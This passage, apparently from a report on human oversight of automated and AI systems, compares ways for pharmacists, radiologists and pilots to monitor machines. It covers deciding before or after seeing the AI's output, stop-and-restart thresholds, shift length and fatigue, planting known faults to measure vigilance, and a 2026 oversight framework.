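Nobody can sort or sample a flight in this way, because a fault can begin at any moment. Checks at each waypoint do sample the flight over time, though, and a longer interval between them lets an unnoticed error grow larger.

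### Own judgement before or after the machine's

Seeing the machine's answer first saves time and is unavoidable when the machine decides the order of the work. For example, a radiologist who opens the scan at the top of a triage list already knows why it is there. Deciding before seeing the machine's answer should help most with problems the machine does not mark, and it gives the organisation a record of what people catch unaided.

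Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people make better decisions when they see the advice before or after giving their own answer. Kim and colleagues describe a study by Yin's group in which physicians diagnosed more accurately when the advice came after their first answer. In a study by Fogliato's group, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's findings from the start. Those who had to answer first rarely changed their minds, so they gained little from correct advice.

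A third option is to show the machine's evidence without its recommendation. Lester and colleagues describe an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina that compared advice before a decision, advice after it, and an explanation with no recommendation. All three improved accuracy, but only the explanation on its own also helped people learn. This would suit a trainee, who has to learn to work without the machine. But it takes more effort and may be impractical for hundreds of cases a day.

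If the person decides first, the software can interrupt only when its answer differs from theirs. This saves reading time but makes every wrong interruption easy to notice. In the 2026 experiment on timing, pharmacists' trust in the software changed by an average of 3.0 points out of 100 after a correct prediction and 15.8 points after a wrong one. Kim and colleagues suggest interrupting only when the software's confidence is high, which would reduce needless interruptions but also withhold some correct ones.

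When the main danger is that the machine will fail to flag a problem, and each item takes only seconds to inspect, the person should usually decide before seeing the machine's result. When delay causes the harm, as with a possible brain bleed, the machine should give its result first, and the person should still read the whole scan. Pilots cannot avoid seeing what the autopilot is doing, but they can get some of the benefit of deciding first by stating what the aircraft should do next before it does it.

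### What triggers an intervention, and who may stop the system

Fixed limits, such as those for speed callouts in a cockpit, make intervening routine. But they work only for problems that someone has anticipated and can measure, so monitors also need room for judgement. Monitors who rely on judgement alone may delay acting, as several lone pilots did in the simulator before they woke the captain.

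A pharmacist can set aside a suspicious vial without knowing whether the robot has a fault, but deciding to shut down the robot takes evidence from many vials. A daily count of the faulty items caught can supply that evidence. In the example, a person checking the riskiest tenth of items catches about seven faulty ones on an average day. If faults occur independently, chance alone would produce 15 or more catches on about one day in 120. An organisation could stop the machine and investigate whenever the day's count reaches 15, which would cause about three unnecessary investigations a year. If the fault rate doubled, the count would reach 15 on about half of all days, so staff would usually notice within two days.

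This rule would miss a new kind of fault that the sorting ranks as low-risk, which is another reason to keep the random sample.

In the two examples by Gaube and colleagues, different people have the power to stop a system. Air traffic controllers and their supervisors may disable a malfunctioning tool immediately. In the radiology example, the reporting radiologist may override the AI or stop displaying its output, but senior staff decide whether to suspend it for everyone. Leaving that decision to senior staff prevents one person's bad experience from depriving a whole hospital of a useful tool. But a radiologist who notices at 3 a.m. that every scan has received the same score should not have to wait for a committee to suspend it.

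One solution is to let anyone in the role stop the machine, but let only a named person restart it after finding the cause. This is safe only if the organisation has planned how to handle the machine's work while it is stopped. A pharmacy that normally checks the riskiest tenth would have 28 hours of checking a day if the sorting stopped, in addition to its other tasks. Staff who know that nobody is available to do this will hesitate to stop the machine.

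### How long a shift lasts

Laboratory studies of the vigilance decrement would suggest changing people over about every half hour, but mammogram readers do not fit that pattern. According to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, readers in the English screening service assess about two women's mammograms a minute. They usually read a batch of 30 to 50 without a break, which takes 15 to 25 minutes.

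*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports no significant vigilance decrement among experts who read up to 200 women's mammograms in a row, which would take about 100 minutes. As the session went on, they read faster and recalled fewer healthy women. The only other study on the subject found a small decline in sensitivity. Both results could come from readers becoming more reluctant to recall anyone as they go. A designer who looks only at false alarms would mistake that reluctance for better performance.

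The same paper recommends letting readers choose when to take breaks and protecting them from interruptions. Readers who took shorter breaks made fewer false positive recalls at the start of the next batch, which may be because people need time to get back into the work after a longer break. But the readers chose their own breaks, and those who took long ones may already have been tired or been called away to something demanding.

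Breaks can be worthwhile even if accuracy stays the same. In *Take a break*, radiologists read three-dimensional breast X-rays for two hours. Those who had a break felt less tired and showed less fatigue in their blinking, but their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the others. The study may have missed a difference because the readers were experienced and the number of cases was limited.

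A mammogram reader has a new image every half minute, whereas a pilot in cruise may have nothing to decide for an hour. The mammography results therefore don't support long solo watches in a cockpit, and captains in the simulator reported severe fatigue and boredom. Pharmacists check at a pace similar to radiologists, so a pharmacy could reasonably start by letting them choose their own breaks and measure whether errors increase late in a session.

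Where two people check the same items, they can also work through them in different orders. In English breast screening, both readers normally follow the same order, so if they tire, they are both tired when they read the same women's mammograms. Changing the order takes little effort, but the gain will be small if readers' performance does not decline much as they work.

### How to notice lapses

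Complaints and later diagnoses come too late to warn anyone that a person's attention is slipping, and a normal checking time doesn't prove that the check was careful.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a more direct method that many airports use. They project stored images of bombs, guns and knives onto the X-rays of real bags, so screeners see threats more often and learn at once whether they spotted them. The screeners' responses also let the airport measure their performance, which real threats are too rare to allow.

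A pharmacy could do the same with vials it knows are wrong. Suppose it plants five a day among the 1,000 items one person checks, for a total of 100 over 20 days. If the person catches 81, their true detection rate is probably within about eight percentage points of 81%. A fall to 60% would be noticeable within a month, and checking the planted items takes less than a minute a day.

Planted faults have to resemble the errors the machine makes, or people will learn to recognise the tests. The machine should mark some of these faults as correct, because the person is most likely to let those through. Staff should know the tests exist, and the organisation should use the results to change the work before it blames anyone.

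In radiology, a department can add old mammograms with a known outcome to the worklist, as researchers did for the experiment on rare cancers. This takes more effort than adding test cases in a pharmacy, because the old images must look current and the reports must stay out of real patients' records. Nobody should plant a fault in an aircraft with passengers on board, so airlines have to run this test in the simulator. Pilots expect trouble there, so they probably do better than they would in the fifth hour of a quiet night flight.

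### How the choices compare with the 2026 framework

Gaube and colleagues separate the task that people do with an AI system from the oversight of that task. They add a third layer, compliance, to real-time and systemic oversight. In the compliance layer, overseers enforce laws and contracts. Overseers in every layer repeat the same cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening.

In their radiology example, AI software looks for bleeding and other urgent findings on head CT scans. The radiologist who reads the scan both uses the AI and oversees it, by comparing its output with the image, earlier scans and the patient's history. If the AI is wrong, the radiologist changes the report and passes any recurring problem to the systemic layer, where senior radiologists and safety staff review alert rates, clusters of overrides and processing times, typically every week or month.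 They can retrain staff, limit the AI to certain patients or suspend it.

The framework has one advantage over the sequence of choices above, which is that it requires the organisation to name the people beyond the front line. Someone choosing a sample size and a shift length can forget to decide who will read the results. When the researchers applied their template to hiring, by writing down each role, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other, as two pilots or two mammogram readers can.

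Under the framework, an overseer should have understanding and control. A commentary on medical AI, summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, also lists these, along with time to assess the system's output and authority to challenge it.

The framework is less helpful with quantities. Its radiology example lists time pressure, interruptions and heavy workload as constraints, but doesn't estimate how many scans a radiologist can check properly. It warns that radiologists may be unsure when to intervene, but leaves most decisions to override the AI to their discretion. It also doesn't specify whether they should form an opinion before seeing the AI's. A template for fields as different as hiring and insulin pumps can't give one number for all of them, but a hospital that fills it in without adding its own numbers could describe an oversight role that nobody has time to perform.

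The monitoring in the example also depends heavily on somebody noticing a problem, since that is what leads to overrides, discrepancies and incident reports. If the software and the radiologist both miss a small bleed, none of these signals appears until the patient gets worse. The senior radiologist who audits decisions in the example could catch such errors earlier, but only if the audit includes scans on which the radiologist and the AI agreed.
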